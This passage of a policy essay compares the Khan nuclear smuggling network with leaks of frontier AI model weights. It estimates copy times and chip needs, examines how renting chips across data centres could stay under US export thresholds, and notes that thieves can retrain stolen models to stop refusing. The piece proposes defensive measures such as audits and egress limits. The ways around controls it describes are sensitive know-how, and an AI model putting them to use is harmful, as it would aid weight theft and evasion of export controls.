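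Khan's suppliers started by buying for Pakistan and looked for other customers when its large orders stopped. Businesses that evade AI restrictions could develop in the same way. A reseller with thousands of false accounts can use them for any client, and a smuggler who knows which companies will sign for restricted chips can supply any buyer. A seller of weights would need fewer middlemen than Khan did, because a file requires no workshops or false end-user certificates, but the buyer might still need middlemen to get chips.

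The best-supported parallel is that a secret is only as safe as its least careful holder. Khan reached Urenco's designs through a small contractor that had talked its way around the consortium's rules. LLaMA and the Mistral model have already leaked in a similar way, through people outside the companies that made them.

### What does not carry over

Weights have more in common with the network's files than with its centrifuges, but they differ from both.

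| | Centrifuge plant | Weapon design file | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About a million parts in Libya's order | 58 pages in the rediscovered Tinner papers | About a terabyte for a trillion-parameter model |
| How it travels | By ship and plane, through customs | On paper, on a drive or by email | On a drive or over a network |
| What the recipient still needs | Uranium gas and practised engineers | Fissile material and the rest of the design | Chips, electricity and engineers to run the software |
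| Can anyone take it back? | Yes, by counting and removing the machines | Not with confidence | Not with confidence |
| How long it stays useful | Decades | Decades | Months as a leading model, though it keeps its abilities |

Someone who obtains a model's weights is much closer to a working product than someone who obtains bomb drawings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that information about weapon design has often not been enough for proliferation, because the hard part is making the fissile material. Training is the hard part of producing an AI model, and the weights are its result. They are therefore more like enriched uranium than a weapon design, except that anyone who has them can copy them.

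A seizure like that of the BBC China would therefore do little to stop a leak of weights. Taking five containers off the ship kept their contents from Libya, but taking a drive from a courier works only if he hasn't already sent the file to someone else, which the police can't tell from the drive. The parts from the ship also gave the Americans and British evidence they could show Libya without exposing their informers. A developer may be able to recognise its own model when it turns up somewhere, as Mistral did, but only after the model has leaked.

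The CIA and MI6 watched Khan for more than three years before they stopped a shipment. They could wait because Libya was making so little progress with the hardware. An agency that spent a week watching someone who had stolen model weights, hoping to identify his customers, might find that they all had the file already.

Leaked model weights would be easier to use than the centrifuges Libya bought and failed to run. Libya's engineers lacked practice, whereas many programmers know how to run a language model and can download free software to do it. Running a frontier model across many chips is more difficult, but plenty of engineers at cloud companies do this for a living.

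A leaked model might even help its new owners make up for skills they lack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that AI may make tacit knowledge less of a barrier by guiding less experienced people through the steps of making a weapon. Libya's technicians had manuals for assembly and testing and still got stuck. Unlike a manual, a model can answer questions, but its users would still need practice balancing real rotors.

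### Copying and running a terabyte

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes up one byte. The time needed to send it over a connection of one gigabit per second is:

- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

Many offices have a connection this fast, and a terabyte also fits on a portable drive. AI Frontiers describes copying such a file as trivial for someone with unthrottled access. The material that Swiss police seized from the Tinners was about half this size and was stored on more than 80 drives. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the file size and the copying time, usually with some loss of quality.

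Running the model takes more equipment. All the weights normally have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the terabyte of weights takes at least 13. The owner would want two servers with eight H100s each, to leave room for the text the model is working on. A single server is enough with eight of the newer B200s, which have about 180 gigabytes each.

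Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on just one or two servers. A single copy can do only a limited amount of work at a time, however, and a thief who wanted to run thousands in parallel would need a data centre.

### Computing power as the remaining barrier

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips are where they should be, and owners would have to prove they had scrapped old ones. A chip could also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known places, and shut down if it had crossed a border without permission.

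Chips are in some ways easier to control than centrifuge parts were, because few companies can make the most advanced ones, while Khan could have aluminium casings cut in an ordinary Malaysian factory. But the paper's main evidence that restricting chips would hold back rogue actors is that models trained with more computing power perform better. This is a good reason to think restrictions would hinder training, but much weaker evidence that they would hinder someone who already has the weights.

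The black-market price of chips gives an idea of how large the barrier is. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million in November 2026. One rack could easily hold the terabyte model. Libya thought it had agreed to pay Khan $200 million, about 70 times as much, for a plant that never ran. A rich terrorist group or criminal gang might be able to raise $2.8 million, and it could rent the chips for far less if a cloud company accepted it as a customer.

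The United States tightened its control of rented chips that month. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by renting.

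The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of computing power. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* converts this to roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

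That limit is low for training a frontier model, but it leaves room to run many copies of a stolen one. At 16 H100s or eight B200s per copy, a data centre could rent out enough chips for more than 40 copies of the terabyte model before reaching the threshold. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one system. Separate copies of a model do not need to be connected, so a customer could run 40 in one place and 40 in another without reaching the threshold.

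Parts of the rule address weaknesses that Khan's suppliers exploited. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries because of the risk of diversion, including Malaysia, where the network had its best-known factory. It also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived. But the exporter must have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and prosecutors of Khan's network repeatedly struggled to prove what suppliers knew.

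None of this is aimed at a terrorist group or a disgruntled engineer who rents two servers through an ordinary company in Europe. Only the cloud company could stop that customer, and it might not recognise the stolen model. Developers want confidential computing to protect their weights on other people's machines, but it could also hide stolen weights from the machines' owners.

The United States has dropped its export control on the weights themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced one for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights. Stealing weights is still a crime, but the export control would also have covered a holder who willingly sent them abroad, as Khan did with Pakistan's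 centrifuges. The chip rules do not replace that control.

### Does a leak still matter when open models are close behind?

The best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest private ones. Anyone who wants to use a capable model without supervision can legally download one, and will soon be able to download a better one. Training is also getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to train an equivalent model every eight months. If that continues, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $25 million two years later, even if chips did not get cheaper. On this view, a leak gives away only a few months' advantage, and strict security slows research for little benefit.

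Kemp makes a similar argument about centrifuges, and it also applies to model weights, most strongly to those of old models. A thief would gain almost nothing by copying a model that open-weight models had already surpassed, so developers have little reason to guard all their models equally well.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is no permanent solution, but they think it gives society time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment. For the newest models, a delay of a few months could be enough to fix software flaws that a model can exploit, but it is hardly enough to prepare a health service for an engineered disease.

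A leak also removes the developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can refuse requests for such help only while it controls the model, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models too. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, a leak of the private one adds little. The damage from a leak therefore depends on what the stolen model can do that open models can't, and for how long. That gap would last longer if the developer was using the model internally and had not released it, or if governments adopted Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to forbid the release of weights for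 models as skilled as expert virologists. Under such a ban, open models would stop catching up in virology, and guarding the private ones would become more important.

### Measures the case supports

The Khan case most strongly supports holding partners to the developer's own security standard. Urenco had a rule that should have kept Khan away from its secrets, but it let a contractor decide for itself whether the rule applied. A developer that sends its weights to a cloud company or a government laboratory should not rely on the recipient's word that it meets the standard.

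The weakest partner deserves attention first. Suppose, for illustration, that five organisations hold the weights, four with a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a year and one with a 20 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 23 percent. Eliminating the risk from the four careful holders would reduce it only to 20 percent, while lowering the fifth holder's risk to 1 percent would reduce it to about 5 percent.

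The case for independent audits is nearly as strong. Nobody from outside KRL is known to have counted its centrifuges, and Khan and his supporters fought off the first audit. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* says that Khan's network and Iran's secret programme showed the need to go beyond passive inspections. AI Frontiers reports that the US National Security Agency brought in independent audits and required two people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013.

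An audit of weights would have to work differently from an audit of centrifuges, because counting copies is of limited use. The Swiss learned this when a prosecutor found a forgotten set of the Tinner papers in his own archive. Auditors would do better to check who can read the weights and whether the access records match what staff were supposed to be doing. They would also need the power to examine senior people and someone outside the company to report to, since Pakistani officials found out a good deal about Khan and then stopped investigating.

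A duty to report suspected leaks also has strong support. Dutch officials suspected Khan by the autumn of 1975 but did not tell Britain or Germany, although a treaty required them to. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security. But the Dutch case also shows that a duty to report can fail when nobody enforces it. The duty would have to cover suspicions, because a report made after someone has copied the weights comes too late to get them back.

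Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies should also share information about employees they have dismissed as serious security risks. Such a list would not have included Khan, because he resigned. It might have included Frits Veerman, the photographer who reported Khan and later lost his job, if his employer had called him a risk. Any reporting system for AI companies should let employees go directly to an outside body and protect them when they do.

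The Khan case only moderately supports keeping fewer copies of model weights. Switzerland's trouble with the Tinner files shows how quickly organisations lose track of duplicates, but fewer copies of the centrifuge designs would not have stopped Khan, because his employers gave him the originals to work on. Reducing the number of people who can open the weights without someone else present would address a case like his more directly. He spent 16 days unsupervised with the German designs, and a second person in the room would have made it much harder for him to copy them.

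The Khan case offers the least evidence about limits on how fast data can leave a system, and the argument for them rests on arithmetic. To make copying the terabyte take a full year, a developer would have to hold outgoing traffic to about 32 kilobytes, or very roughly 8,000 tokens of text, a second. This might suit an isolated research system, but a popular public service sends out far more. The developer could limit each server separately, though a thief might then collect pieces of the file from several of them. Such limits also would not stop someone with physical access to the machine from copying the file onto a drive and carrying it out, much as Khan carried drawings home from FDO.
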